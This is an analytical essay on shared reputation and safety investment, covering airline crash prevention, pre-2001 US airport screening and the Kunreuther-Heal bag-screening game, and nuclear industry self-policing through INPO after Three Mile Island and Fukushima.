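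Airlines' shares did not move significantly on average, but shares fell at airlines with a high proportion of Boeing aircraft in their fleets, at low-cost airlines and at airlines with poor safety records. Cró and colleagues call this guilt by association. Another explanation is that these airlines expected to receive their new aircraft late. Cró and colleagues report that Ryanair, which they describe as having an all-Boeing fleet, faced delays to 30% of the aircraft it had ordered. The results for low-cost airlines and Boeing-heavy fleets are also not independent, since low-cost airlines often save money by flying a single type of aircraft.

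Free-riding contributed little to Boeing's safety problems. Cró and colleagues say Boeing cut costs on the MAX under pressure to compete with Airbus's A320neo. A 2024 US government audit of MAX production found failures in 33 of 89 tests, five years after the crashes had caused Boeing heavy losses. A manufacturer may therefore be slow to fix its production even when it bears much of the reputational damage from its crashes.

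### Do airlines spend too little on safety?

Airlines have some reason to prevent crashes even if passengers know nothing about safety. Savage writes an airline's expected safety cost per flight as

expected cost = e(S) + (1 − S) × D

where S is the probability that a flight does not crash, e(S) is what the airline spends on prevention per flight, and D is what a crash would cost the airline. Each further improvement in safety is more expensive than the last. The airline minimizes its expected cost by improving safety until the next improvement would cost more than it saves in expected crash losses.

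If a crash would cost an airline $300 million and new equipment would prevent one crash in every 10 million flights, the equipment would be worth $30 per flight to the airline. If insurers paid $250 million of the cost of the crash and did not change their premiums, the equipment would be worth only $5 per flight. In practice premiums rise after a crash, and insurers have their own reasons to check how carefully an airline operates.

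An airline that spends more on safety than the cost-minimizing amount needs passengers who will pay for the extra safety. US airlines do not set themselves apart by safety, although standard economic theory suggests that two airlines could both profit if one sold safer flights at a higher price and the other sold cheaper, riskier ones, because they would compete less on price. Savage finds that US airlines seldom mention their safety records in advertising, and that the records of similar airlines are usually statistically indistinguishable.

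Airlines stay silent about safety partly because boasting about it seems unseemly and might remind travellers that aircraft crash, which would reduce demand for every airline. At most, they hint at it, for example by advertising how experienced their mechanics are. This custom helps protect the industry's shared reputation, but it makes it harder for an unusually careful airline to earn its own, and passengers will not pay for extra care they do not notice.

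Public fear is not a reliable substitute for this information. Savage cites a survey of 30 common risks in which people gave commercial aviation the highest score for dread. Strong dread should make passengers willing to pay a lot for safety, but passengers who overestimate the risk may not give an airline full credit for reducing it. In a simple monopoly model, this leads the airline to provide too little safety.

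An airline could also save money by quietly cutting precautions while charging the same fares. Even a very careless airline may not crash noticeably more often for several years. Savage writes that most accidents require several safeguards to fail at once, so removing one may have no obvious effect. He cites Nance (1986), who argued that after deregulation, maintenance managers struggled to resist cuts because they could not show how much risk each cut would add.

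If airlines cut precautions when they need money, less profitable airlines should have more accidents. Savage reports that Rose (1990) tested this with data on 35 large US scheduled airlines from 1957 to 1986. An airline whose operating margin was one standard deviation below average had a 7.5% higher accident rate. The relationship was significant only at the 10% level, and it held for the small and medium-sized airlines in the sample but not for the large ones.

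Raghavan and Rhoades (2005) found much the same for 12 major and 18 regional US airlines between 1980 and 2002. Overall, less profitable airlines had more accidents, but the relationship was not significant among the major airlines.

Canadian data only partly fit this pattern. Dionne and colleagues (1997) studied 120 airlines from 1976 to 1987 and found that more profitable small airlines had more accidents. Less surprisingly, small airlines that spent more on maintenance had fewer accidents, and those with large debts and negative equity were less safe than those with positive equity. An airline that owes more than it owns has little left to lose in a crash, so this last result fits the theory of judgment-proof firms.

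None of these studies shows that airlines free-ride on a shared reputation. They compare airlines' finances, and a struggling airline might cut precautions even if passengers judged every airline separately. Savage points out that crashes can also cause financial trouble, so this may explain part of the link between weak finances and poor safety. The studies do suggest that small, financially weak airlines are the most likely to spend too little on safety. Inexperience can also make an airline less safe. Airlines that entered the US market in the early 1990s were noticeably less safe than established ones, though those that entered in the early 1980s were not.

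### Rules for everyone and shared reports

After a serious crash, regulators often impose new rules on airlines that had nothing to do with it. In February 2009 a turboprop operated by Colgan Air crashed near Buffalo, New York, killing 50 people. The passengers had bought their tickets from Continental Airlines, a larger company. Savage mentions a common belief that pilots at regional airlines have less experience and work longer hours than those at large airlines, and investigators looked into the pilots' experience and working hours after the crash.

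Congress responded with a law that generally requires new co-pilots at every US passenger airline to have 1,500 hours of flying experience, up from 250. Military pilots and some graduates of aviation courses need fewer. Yet both Colgan pilots already had more than 1,500 hours. The rule burdened regional airlines most, because large airlines already tended to hire experienced pilots. A regional airline could not avoid the rule by showing that its training was good.

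No US passenger airline had another crash with mass casualties until the Washington collision in 2025, almost sixteen years later. It is hard to know how much the rule contributed, because crashes were already rare and regulators also introduced new training requirements and limits on working hours after the Colgan crash.

Airlines also cooperate on safety voluntarily. In 1997, after two major US crashes the previous year, a White House commission called for an 80% cut in the fatal accident rate within ten years. The government, airlines, manufacturers and pilots' unions then set up the Commercial Aviation Safety Team. Its members study accidents and near misses together, agree on changes to equipment, training and procedures, and adopt many of them without waiting for a regulation.

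For this work they need to know about mistakes that did not end in a crash. Since 1976 pilots and air traffic controllers have been able to send confidential reports to a system run by NASA, the US space agency, and those who report an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty. Airlines later began to pool their own incident reports and flight data. Airlines customarily don't compete on safety, which probably makes this sharing easier, since an airline loses little commercial advantage by telling its rivals what went wrong.

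The fatal accident rate in the United States fell steeply in the decade after the team began its work. New aircraft and better warning systems also helped, and some of these would have arrived without the team. The team is weaker evidence of past free-riding than a purely private agreement would be, because the government had asked for the improvement and took part in the work.

### Why flying became so safe

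Crashes are too rare for passengers to learn much about a particular airline from its record. Savage cites Barnett (2010), which found that the risk of death on airlines from rich countries was about 1 in 14 million per flight between 2000 and 2007. At that rate, if every fatal crash killed everyone on board, an airline with a million flights a year would have a fatal crash every 14 years on average. It would have a 49% chance of going ten years without one, and an airline twice as dangerous would still have a 24% chance.

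Differences between groups of countries are much easier to see. Barnett put the risk at about 1 in 2 million for newly industrialized countries and those that had recently become rich, and 1 in 800,000 for the remaining developing countries. He found no significant differences within any of these groups. Regulation may explain part of this pattern, because airlines in one country follow the same rules and use many of the same airports and controllers. But Savage points out that people in poorer countries face greater risks of all kinds, so the gap may reflect poverty as well as weak regulation.

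Being able to trace blame has also helped, though probably not by steering customers towards safer airlines. Passengers had largely returned within two months of the Sioux City crash, and in Taiwan the loss of traffic lasted about two and a half months. A full accident investigation usually takes a year or more, so most passengers have stopped reacting by the time investigators publish the cause. Engineers, regulators, insurers and courts can still act on the findings.

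Passengers can still abandon an airline that becomes notorious. In 2014, one Malaysia Airlines aircraft disappeared and a missile shot down another over Ukraine. Passengers moved to rivals even though the airline cut its fares aggressively, and the government took full ownership of it. Neither loss resulted from an ordinary lapse in maintenance or training, so an airline can become notorious without being careless.

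The worst crashes seem to do some harm to rivals that were not at fault, but the evidence gives little reason to think that free-riding has been the main threat to airline safety. Financial weakness explains more of the differences in accident rates, and inexperience may explain some of the poor record of new airlines. Large US airlines have kept improving even though passengers can barely tell them apart. Rules hold them all to a minimum safety standard, and they pool reports so that they can correct dangerous practices before anyone dies.

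## Airport passenger screening before September 2001

The airlines that pooled reports to prevent crashes also ran the security checkpoints at US airports. There is much stronger evidence that they spent too little on these checkpoints than on preventing crashes. In 1973, after a series of hijackings, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began requiring airlines to screen every passenger for weapons. The airlines paid for the screening, and most hired security companies to do it. By 2000, almost 100 companies employed about 18,000 screeners, who checked more than 2 million passengers a day.

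A lapse at one airline's checkpoint could endanger other airlines. Anyone who got past a checkpoint could move freely around the secured part of the airport and board another airline's flight. Every year, screeners found loaded guns on connecting passengers who had already passed through a checkpoint at another airport.

### Low pay and missed weapons

In *Aviation Security* (2000), Congress's auditor, then called the General Accounting Office (GAO), described passenger screening fifteen months before the attacks of 11 September 2001. Screening companies at many of the largest airports paid a starting wage of $6 an hour or less, and some paid the federal minimum of $5.15. At one airport, screeners started at $6.25, while a fast-food restaurant there started its staff at $7.

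Few screeners stayed long. Turnover at 19 large airports averaged 126% in the year to April 1999, so companies replaced more screeners in a year than they employed at any one time. One airport trained 993 screeners in about a year, and only 142 of them still worked there at the end.

To test the screeners, FAA agents posed as passengers and tried to carry guns and other standard test objects through checkpoints. Screeners missed 13% of the objects in 1978 and 20% in 1987. The FAA has kept the results secret since 1997, but GAO reported that between 1998 and 1999 screeners became worse at finding both standard objects and simulated bombs in carry-on bags. The FAA's combined figure still improved, because easier tests made up a larger share of the total. GAO also reported that in a joint test in 1998, screeners in another country had a detection rate more than twice that of American screeners,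 so the American rate must have been below 50%.

If all 18,000 screeners worked full time, raising their wages by $1 an hour would have cost only about $36 million a year, or five cents for each passenger they checked.

This evidence dates from before the attacks, so hindsight did not bias it. But better screeners might not have stopped the hijackers, because the rules at the time let passengers carry knives with blades shorter than four inches.

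### When danger can arrive from another airline

Kunreuther and Heal (2002), in *Interdependent Security*, explain why an airline might decline a precaution that would be worth its cost if the airline faced no risk from others. They model the screening of checked bags, some of which transfer between airlines without a second inspection. The bomb that destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland, in 1988 was in such a bag.

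Suppose two airlines can each screen bags at a cost of c. If an airline does not screen, a bomb it accepts has probability p of exploding on that airline's aircraft and probability q of being transferred to the other airline and exploding there. An airline loses L if a bomb explodes on its aircraft. Screening removes the danger from an airline's own bags but not from bags transferred from the other airline.

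Kunreuther and Heal set c at 185, L at 1,000, p at 20% and q at 10%. These risks are far higher than the real ones, but they keep the arithmetic simple. The expected costs are:

| | B screens | B does not screen |
|---|---|---|
| **A screens** | A: 185, B: 185 | A: 285, B: 200 |
| **A does not screen** | A: 200, B: 285 | A: 280, B: 280 |

If B screens, the only danger to A comes from A's own bags. They carry an expected loss of 200, so A gains by paying 185 to screen them. If B does not screen, A would pay 185 and still expect to lose 100 from B's bags, for a total of 285.

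If neither airline screens, A's expected loss is 280, of which 200 comes from its own bags and 80 from B's. In the model, a second bomb does no further harm, so B's bags matter only in the 80% of cases where A's own bags have not already caused an explosion. Screening costs A 185 and therefore saves it 200 if B also screens, but only 180 if B does not. If each airline expects the other not to screen, neither will, although each would be 95 better off if both did.

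More generally, both outcomes are possible when

pL(1 − q) < c < pL

Within this range, each airline will screen if it is confident that the other will too. If screening costs 250, neither airline would screen, whatever the other did, because screening would save it at most 200. Yet a rule forcing both to screen would leave each better off, since each would pay 250 instead of expecting to lose 280.

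When catastrophes are rare, the main problem in this model is that each airline ignores the danger its bags pose to the other, so a rule matters more than confidence that the other airline will screen. Suppose an explosion costs 1 million, p is 0.02% and q is 0.01%. The range of screening costs in which confidence matters shrinks from 180–200 to 199.98–200. But at costs from 200 to almost 300, neither airline screens and both would gain from a rule.

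This physical dependence would exist even if passengers knew which airline was to blame for an attack. In Kunreuther and Heal's model, an airline gains less from precautions when other airlines are careless, because a bomb they failed to detect may destroy its aircraft anyway. This is the opposite of Baniak and Grajzl's model of shared reputation, where a firm gains more from precautions when others are careless.

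An airline can also take measures that protect it from physical danger but not from public fear. The Israeli airline El Al inspected bags transferred from other airlines. Kunreuther and Heal suggest that airlines could refuse bags from competitors that did not screen them, or that their trade association could require its members to screen bags.

### How many passengers stayed away

The attackers hijacked aircraft from only two airlines, American and United, but demand fell across the industry. Ito and Lee (2003), in *Assessing the Impact of the September 11 Terrorist Attacks on U.S. Airline Demand*, separated the immediate shock from the lasting fall. They used monthly figures for domestic traffic from 1986 to November 2003 and allowed for the season, the state of the economy and other events such as the Iraq war. They then modelled the effect of the attacks as

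effect on traffic = lasting fall + initial shock / T²

where T is 1 in September 2001, 2 in October and so on. The shock therefore shrinks to a quarter of its original size in the second month and a ninth in the third.

Ito and Lee estimate that the initial shock reduced traffic by about 31%, an effect that had almost disappeared by February 2002. Part of that drop came from the government grounding all flights for more than two days. The lasting fall was about 7.4%, and it showed no sign of shrinking by the end of their data. Fares also fell by about 10%. If traffic had fallen only because airlines cut flights, fares should have risen, so the fall in both suggests that people had become less willing to fly.

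Some of the lasting fall may reflect inconvenience rather than fear, because the new security checks made flying slower. Between the year to June 2001 and the year to June 2003, the number of passengers on trips of less than 250 miles fell by 26%, compared with 1% for trips of more than 2,500 miles. Inconvenience could explain this difference, because delays matter most to travellers who could drive instead. But frightened travellers can also drive short distances more easily than long ones, so Ito and Lee cannot say how much of the fall was due to inconvenience and how much to fear.

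Ordinary crashes had almost no effect on total domestic traffic in the same model, though individual airlines can lose passengers after a crash. People seem to avoid the whole industry only after an exceptional event, and even then the effect varies between markets. *Effects of Large-Scale Violent Events on the Demand for International Scheduled Air Traffic*, which covers 443 airlines worldwide, finds that the September attacks had only a small effect on the global industry.

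### Relief for the airlines and a federal takeover

Eleven days after the attacks, the United States enacted a law that gave airlines up to $5 billion in cash and up to $10 billion in loan guarantees. The law also capped the airlines' liability for the attacks at their insurance coverage and set up a public fund for victims and their families. Applicants to the fund generally gave up the right to sue the airlines. Most of the nearly 3,000 people killed were on the ground, so even airlines that cooperated perfectly to protect their own business would have had too little reason to prevent such an attack.

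In November 2001 Congress made a new federal agency, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), responsible for screening. Within a year, federal employees had replaced private screeners at nearly all commercial airports. An airline could no longer save money by hiring a cheaper contractor and leaving its competitors exposed to the risk.

The federal government took over screening so quickly after the attacks that it removed a chance to learn why the airlines had spent so little on it. If the airlines had simply underestimated the danger, they might have raised screeners' pay on their own.

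### Was free-riding to blame?

We would expect low wages if airlines were free-riding, but also if they thought an attack was very unlikely. None of the 13 hijackings worldwide in 1999 involved a US airline. But police in the Philippines had uncovered a plot in 1995 to blow up 12 US airliners in one day, and the FBI was warning that terrorists increasingly aimed for mass casualties. GAO did not investigate how likely the airlines thought an attack was.

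Federal standards were also lax. The FAA required only 12 hours of classroom training and 40 hours of on-the-job training. It could fine an airline up to $11,000 when a screener missed a standard test object, but imposed no fine for missing a simulated bomb. Raising every screener's pay by $1 an hour would have cost as much each year as about 3,300 maximum fines. GAO had called for performance standards in 1987, and in 1996 Congress ordered the FAA to certify screening companies, but the FAA did not expect to certify any until 2002.

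Canadian airlines were also responsible for screening, but screeners there earned more than the starting wage at an airport fast-food restaurant, and their turnover was about 50% a year or less. They received more classroom training than American screeners, and the government certified each of them and retested them every two years. Airline responsibility for screening therefore didn't make turnover as high as in the United States inevitable, and stricter government standards may explain the difference. GAO had no Canadian detection rates, so it could not determine whether Canadian screeners also found more weapons.

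The differences between US airports do not fit a simple account of free-riding either. If airlines neglected checkpoints because they shared an airport with many others, screener turnover should have been highest where no airline dominated. But it was 53% at John F. Kennedy in New York and 88% at Los Angeles, where airlines hired four or five screening companies, compared with 416% at St Louis, where TWA carried most of the passengers, and 375% at Atlanta, which Delta dominated. TWA was financially weak, but Delta was not. The comparison is not decisive, because turnover also depends on the local job market, and an airline that dominates one airport still receives passengers from checkpoints elsewhere.

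Foreign officials had another explanation. They said security companies held wages down because they were competing to offer airlines the lowest price. That competition could produce poor screening even if no airline was relying on its rivals' precautions. But an airline that cared enough about security could have required higher wages in its contracts.

The hardest explanation to test is that airlines expected government relief. They received generous help, but Congress passed the relief law after the attacks, and GAO's findings don't show that airlines had counted on it. Budgets and internal memos from before September 2001 might show whether airlines had considered paying more and why they decided against it. Even these records might not separate the effects of physical dependence and shared reputation, because an attack that began at a rival's checkpoint could harm an airline in both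 ways.

### Did later spending go too far?

Critics argue that the government has since spent far more on screening than it is worth. Stewart and Mueller (2018), in *Risk and economic assessment of U.S. aviation security for passenger-borne bomb attacks*, estimate that checkpoints cost $3.5 billion in 2016. They assume a 15% yearly chance that terrorists will attempt a bombing despite the deterrent effect of security, and a loss of $25 billion if it succeeds. Removing the checkpoints while keeping all other security would increase the chance of success by 3.5 percentage points, so the yearly benefit of the checkpoints is

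15% × $25 billion × 3.5% = about $131 million

Stewart and Mueller compare this with a cost of $900 million, because they attribute the rest of the $3.5 billion to preventing hijackings and deterring attackers. Each dollar therefore buys about 15 cents of benefit. A dollar spent on armed air marshals buys two cents. In earlier research, they found that hardened cockpit doors were cost-effective against hijacking.

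These results depend heavily on Stewart and Mueller's judgment. There is little data on how often each measure would stop an attacker, so they turned verbal estimates into numbers, such as 25% for "probably not". Their conclusion about checkpoints holds under some large changes in the assumptions. If screening stopped 45% of attackers instead of 30%, a dollar would still buy only 19 cents of benefit. But checkpoints would roughly break even if terrorists attempted a bombing about once a year.

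Higher spending has not guaranteed good detection. Stewart and Mueller cite covert GAO tests in which screeners often missed concealed bombs.

The airlines may have spent too little on screening in 2000, even if the TSA spends too much. Checkpoints mattered more then, because cockpit doors were flimsy and airlines trained their crews to cooperate with hijackers. Doubling a $6 hourly wage for all 18,000 screeners would have cost about $216 million a year, less than a tenth of what checkpoints cost in 2016, even after adjusting for inflation.

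## Nuclear power after Three Mile Island and Fukushima

After the September 11 attacks, the US government took over passenger screening from the airlines. After the Three Mile Island accident, it let the owners of nuclear plants keep running them, and the owners set up a body to inspect one another's plants. Nuclear power is therefore a good test of whether firms that share a reputation can protect it together.

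### A warning that nobody passed on

The Three Mile Island accident began at 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, when the pumps that fed water to the second reactor's steam generators stopped. A relief valve opened to lower the pressure in the cooling system and then failed to close, so cooling water escaped. The operators saw a high water level in one part of the system, thought the whole system held too much water, and cut back the emergency supply. About half the core melted. The building around the reactor contained most of the radiation. *Panic at Three Mile Island*, from the online engineering history ETHW, describes the physical health effects as negligible, but more than 100,000 residents fled.

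Much the same thing had happened 18 months earlier, in September 1977, at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant whose reactor was also made by Babcock & Wilcox. According to the Kemeny Commission's *Report of the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island*, a relief valve stuck open there too, and the operators mistakenly turned off the emergency cooling. Thirteen months before Three Mile Island, a senior engineer at Babcock & Wilcox wrote a memo warning that the plant had been lucky and urging the company to send operators clear instructions. The commission found that no new instructions resulted. Relief valves had stuck open nine times at the company's plants before Three Mile Island, and the company had not told its customers.

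Free-riding does not explain this failure well. Sending out instructions would have cost almost nothing, and Babcock & Wilcox had a strong reason to prevent an accident at one of its own reactors. But the utilities had no good system for learning from each other's mistakes, and no single utility would have gained enough from such a system to pay for it alone.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses US reactors, had disregarded earlier warnings too. The Kemeny Commission found it so preoccupied with licensing plants that overall safety was not its main concern. If a safety problem affected several plants, the NRC could label it "generic" and license the next plant without solving it.

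### What the other utilities lost

General Public Utilities (GPU), which owned the plant, cut its dividend and warned shareholders that it faced bankruptcy without government help. By 1983 the estimated cost of the clean-up was $975 million.

*The Effect of the Japan 2011 Disaster on Nuclear and Alternative Energy* (Ferstl, Utz and Wimmer, 2012) summarises several studies of how the Three Mile Island accident affected other utilities. Using monthly share prices, Hill and Schneeweis (1983) found that utilities with reactors had significant losses in the month of the accident and the month after, while those without reactors did not. Bowen, Castanias and Daley (1983) used daily prices and also found larger losses at utilities that had reactors or planned to build them, and that these utilities' shares became riskier.

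Borrowing became more expensive too. Barrett, Heuson and Kolb (1986), in *The Effect of Three Mile Island on Utility Bond Risk Premia*, found that investors demanded a higher premium on the bonds of every kind of electric utility, especially those with reactors. This was a serious cost for a utility building a reactor, because it had to borrow heavily for years before the reactor produced any electricity to sell.

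In *A Comparison of the Effects of the Chernobyl and Three Mile Island Nuclear Accidents*, Aktar (2005) found that investors lost more on utilities that were already in trouble with the NRC and on those with reactors near cities. A good record with the regulator therefore seems to have partly protected companies.

Chen, Linke and Zumwalt (1983), in *An Event-Time Analysis of the Three Mile Island Nuclear Accident*, dispute that other utilities lost anything. They followed 17 utilities with reactors and 28 without for 60 weeks before and after the accident. Both groups' abnormal returns stayed near zero, while those of GPU, which owned the reactor, added up to a loss of 121.6% after a year. (A sum of weekly losses can exceed 100%, though shareholders cannot lose more than they invested.) When Chen and colleagues allowed for changes in how each share moved with the market, even GPU's loss was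 no longer statistically significant. Since that test did not detect GPU's loss, it is weak evidence that other utilities lost nothing.

In their figures, the weekly volatility of nuclear utilities' shares roughly doubled after the accident, but so did that of utilities without reactors. Fear of nuclear accidents is unlikely to explain the second increase. Interest rates swung sharply after October 1979, and utility shares are sensitive to them. Investors may also have been nervous before the accident, because the NRC had ordered five nuclear plants to shut two weeks earlier while it re-examined their safety, as *Investigation into the risk perceptions of investors* notes.

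There is stronger evidence that nuclear utilities' share prices fell in the first two months than that the loss lasted. Share prices also don't reflect the full cost, because state regulators set most utilities' prices and often let them recover the cost of new safety equipment from customers.

### How much of the construction slump came first?

J. Samuel Walker's history *Three Mile Island* (2004) calls the accident the most important event in the first fifty years of US nuclear regulation. *Intra-Industry Effects of the Accident at Three Mile Island* (Bowen, Castanias and Daley, 1983) reports that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission tightened its safety rules and took longer to certify new plants, and that utilities cancelled several planned reactors. The undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island stayed shut until 1985.

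People often blame the Three Mile Island accident for ending reactor construction in the United States. According to a count by the anti-nuclear group Beyond Nuclear, reported in the Christian Science Monitor's *The bumpy road to nuclear energy*, US utilities ordered 253 reactors, cancelled 71 before construction began and abandoned another 50 partway through.

Hultman and Koomey (2013) point out that 40% of US reactor cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before the Three Mile Island accident. If we apply that share to Beyond Nuclear's count of 121 abandoned projects, about 48 ended before the accident. Demand for electricity had grown more slowly than utilities expected since the 1973 oil crisis, and construction costs were rising. Utilities ordered only about a dozen reactors in the four years before the accident, compared with about 40 in 1973 alone.

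The accident did not cause all of the other 60% of cancellations either. A utility that had ordered too many reactors in 1973 might have cancelled one in 1981 even without the accident. But the new rules made unfinished plants slower and more expensive to complete, so the accident probably ended some projects that would have survived weak demand. Counting the whole slump as a spillover would greatly exaggerate the harm GPU's accident did to the rest of the industry.

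### How the operators police one another

In December 1979, nine months after the Three Mile Island accident, the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). The title of Joseph Rees's history of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other* (1996), comes from the founding chairman's remark that each licensee was a hostage of the others.

INPO sends a team to each plant, usually about every two years. The team, which includes staff from other companies' plants, watches how people work and checks equipment and records. INPO then grades the plant from 1 (best) to 4. It also collects reports of mistakes and faults from all the plants and circulates the lessons, usually without naming the plant involved. Such a reporting system might have passed on the warning from Davis-Besse.

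The public never sees the grades, but other operators' chief executives do. Rees describes meetings at which INPO showed them how every company had scored. An executive with a poor grade had to sit among colleagues who knew that an accident at his plant could ruin their companies.

A poor grade can also cost money. Most operators buy insurance from Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual owned by its policyholders. According to Trout, NEIL covers only INPO members and uses INPO's inspections to set premiums. Federal rules also require reactor owners to insure against damage to their own plants, so a company that INPO expelled would probably struggle to stay in business. Few industries can discipline a member so strongly. In the model by Fishman and colleagues, the power to discipline members lets a large group with a common name give them a strong incentive to invest in quality.

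Peer pressure has not always been enough. At Peach Bottom, another Pennsylvania plant, INPO criticised the management for years with little effect. The NRC shut the plant in 1987 after it learned that operators had been sleeping on duty. Trout, citing Rees, writes that INPO shared damaging information with the NRC, and that this led the owner's chief executive and chief operating officer to leave. INPO therefore relied on a regulator that could keep the plant shut. Trout also cites the argument that operators keep policing one another only because the government might otherwise regulate them more strictly.

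A shared reputation can also lead companies to hide problems. GPU sued Babcock & Wilcox over the accident, and the trial began to reveal damning facts about GPU's practices and the manufacturer's quality control. Trout reports that the two companies abruptly settled under pressure from other plant owners. INPO also keeps what operators tell it and the grades it gives them secret. Operators may be more candid if nobody will publish what they admit, but outsiders can't tell a plant graded 1 from a plant graded 4, so a careful operator cannot use its grade to earn a separate reputation.

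People have since proposed bodies like INPO for offshore oil and frontier AI, but INPO had some unusual advantages. Most US utilities in 1979 were regional monopolies, so an operator lost no customers by teaching another how to run its plant. Utilities could also usually pass the cost on to their customers.

### Did the plants become safer?

American reactors became more reliable. In 1980 they produced less than 60% of the electricity they could have produced by running at full power all year. The figure has been about 90% since the early 2000s. Emergency shutdowns fell from about seven a year per reactor to less than one.

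But INPO was only one of many changes. The NRC imposed its new rules on all plants in the same years. The accident also led plants to install full-scale simulators of their own control rooms, build models that estimated the risk of each fault, and rewrite their emergency instructions. Operators gained experience, and owners closed some of the worst plants, which raised the industry average. In the 1990s several states deregulated electricity, and many reactors passed to larger companies that earned more when the reactors kept running. No comparable group of American plants stayed outside INPO, so nobody can measure its effect by comparing members with non-members.

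A plant that often breaks down is probably badly run, but a reliable plant is not necessarily protected against catastrophe. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015) analyses nuclear incidents and accidents worldwide by the size of their losses. Moderate losses became less common shortly after Three Mile Island, and the number of incidents fell significantly after Chernobyl in 1986. But the risk of extreme losses did not fall in the same way. The study estimated a 50% chance of another accident at least as costly as Three Mile Island within 10 years, as Chernobyl within 27 years, and as Fukushima within 50 years.

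These estimates are very uncertain because they rest on a handful of extreme accidents, some at reactor types that few countries still use. The pattern is still worrying. Inspectors who watch daily work can correct sloppy habits that cause frequent small failures, but they may miss a hazard that has not yet caused trouble.

Davis-Besse shows how this can happen. In 2002, workers there found that acid from leaking cooling water had eaten a football-sized hole most of the way through the reactor vessel's lid. Only a thin steel lining held back the high-pressure water. The corrosion had gone on for years while both INPO and the NRC inspected the plant. The NRC had wanted the lid inspected by the end of 2001 but let the owner delay until February.

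### Making every operator pay for one accident

American operators had a financial reason to watch each other even before Three Mile Island. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limited how much they would have to pay the public after an accident. They bought private insurance to cover the first part of that amount, and the government promised to cover more. In 1975 Congress began to replace the government's share with payments by the operators. If an accident exhausted the private insurance, every reactor owner in the country would have to pay up to $5 million per reactor, whichever plant was at fault.

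Trout argues that this arrangement failed to make operators police one another because they would pay only after a disaster. He writes that they did not create a mutual insurer or an effective self-regulatory body until they had experienced Three Mile Island and begun paying premiums in advance.

The first part of this claim is not quite right, because several utilities had formed a mutual, Nuclear Mutual Limited, in 1973 to insure their own plants against damage. It later merged with NEIL. Utilities were therefore paying premiums in advance to a mutual before 1979, yet they had nothing like INPO, so advance payment was evidently not enough to produce such a body.

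The payments under the 1975 law were also too small to be a fair test. Suppose that each of about 70 reactors had a 0.1% yearly chance of an accident that would trigger the full payment. The owner of one reactor would expect to pay

70 × 0.1% × $5 million = $350,000 a year

A utility that made its own reactor perfectly safe would save only $5,000. Making all 70 reactors safe, if that were possible, would save it $350,000 but would take a large and expensive effort. Replacing the electricity from a single reactor during a month-long shutdown could easily cost several million dollars.

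Splitting the bill equally gives every operator a reason to police the others but very little reason to take care itself, since it pays no more through this scheme for its own accident than for anyone else's. The incentive to police was weak, and it had little time to work because the payments took effect in 1977, less than two years before the Three Mile Island accident.

After Three Mile Island, private insurers paid the public's claims in full, and operators have never had to make the shared payment. *The Effect of Three Mile Island on Stock Returns* (Davidson and Thornton, 1985) found no significant loss in the shares of companies that belonged to American Nuclear Insurers, the pool that had sold much of this cover. Trout suggests that a mutual owned by the operators handles shared risks better than a pool of outside insurers, though he accepts that nobody knows how many accidents there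 would have been without the pool's inspections.

Congress has since raised the shared payment to about $160 million per reactor, roughly seven times the 1979 amount after adjusting for inflation. This gives operators a much stronger reason to care about each other's plants, but the increase came after INPO was founded, so its separate effect is unknown. Before 1979, the threat of a small shared payment did not lead operators to police each other, but that history doesn't show whether the threat of a large one would.

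### Chernobyl and the spread of peer review

The Soviet reactor that exploded at Chernobyl in April 1986 had a very different design from American reactors and lacked their strong containment buildings, so its failure was weak evidence about the safety of American plants. American utilities' shares still fell over the 20 days after the explosion, with the largest losses at utilities with reactors (Fields and Janjigian 1989, as reported by Ferstl and colleagues).

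Other countries reacted more strongly. Italy voted against nuclear power in a 1987 referendum and had closed all its reactors by 1990. Poland abandoned its first nuclear plant during construction. Trout writes that the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima helped anti-nuclear movements succeed in distant countries such as Germany and Switzerland.

Chernobyl also suggests that an operator can neglect safety without free-riding. The Soviet state ran all of the country's reactors, so it had no rivals to free-ride on. An accident near Leningrad in 1975 and a test in Lithuania in 1983 had revealed dangerous flaws in the type of reactor used at Chernobyl, but officials did not properly warn the operators there. A similar failure preceded the accident at Three Mile Island, although the US industry was structured very differently.

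In 1989 operators from around the world founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), which organises peer reviews much like INPO's. It made these reviews compulsory for its members in 2006, and by 2010 every commercial nuclear plant in the world had received at least one. In 2011 three reactors melted down at Fukushima Daiichi, one of the reviewed plants.

### Two plants and one tsunami

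On 11 March 2011 a tsunami 14 to 15 metres high flooded Fukushima Daiichi, a Japanese nuclear plant owned by Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO). The water disabled the backup generators, and without power the operators could not keep the reactors cool. The government closed the area within 20 kilometres of the plant, where about 80,000 people had lived.

TEPCO had prepared the Fukushima Daiichi plant for a tsunami of 5.7 metres. In 2008 its own engineers used a government forecast of possible earthquakes to calculate that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres. Senior managers asked a society of civil engineers to study the method further instead of ordering new defences. TEPCO gave the figure to the regulator on 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami.

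People still dispute whether this was negligence. In March 2025 Japan's Supreme Court upheld the acquittal of two former executives, accepting that the forecast had not been reliable enough for them to foresee such a wave. A sea wall would have taken about four years to build, so one started in 2008 might not have been ready. But TEPCO could have fitted watertight doors or moved some backup generators uphill in much less time.

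Tohoku Electric's plant at Onagawa was closer to the centre of the earthquake than Fukushima Daiichi, and it faced a tsunami of about 13 metres. The company had built the plant almost 15 metres above the sea, largely because a senior engineer had insisted on that height after studying past tsunamis. The ground sank by about a metre in the earthquake, but the main buildings stayed above the water.

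Tohoku Electric had protected its plant better than TEPCO, although the two companies had the same regulator and shared the same national reputation. If free-riding explained this difference, TEPCO should have been more careful, because it owned more of the reactors that a loss of trust would affect. By Ferstl and colleagues' figures, TEPCO had 38% of the nuclear capacity of Japan's nine listed operators, and Tohoku Electric had 7%.

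### Who paid for Fukushima?

Ferstl and colleagues measured the abnormal returns of companies with nuclear plants in four countries. The first column of results covers the five trading days after the disaster, and the second covers the four weeks after that.

| Companies with nuclear plants | First week | Next four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Japan, all nine | −9.9% | −15.3% |
| Japan, without TEPCO | −3.0% | −8.9% |
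| Germany, two | −6.4% | +1.2% |
| France, one | −6.3% | +3.7% |
| United States, seventeen | −3.2% | +1.3% |

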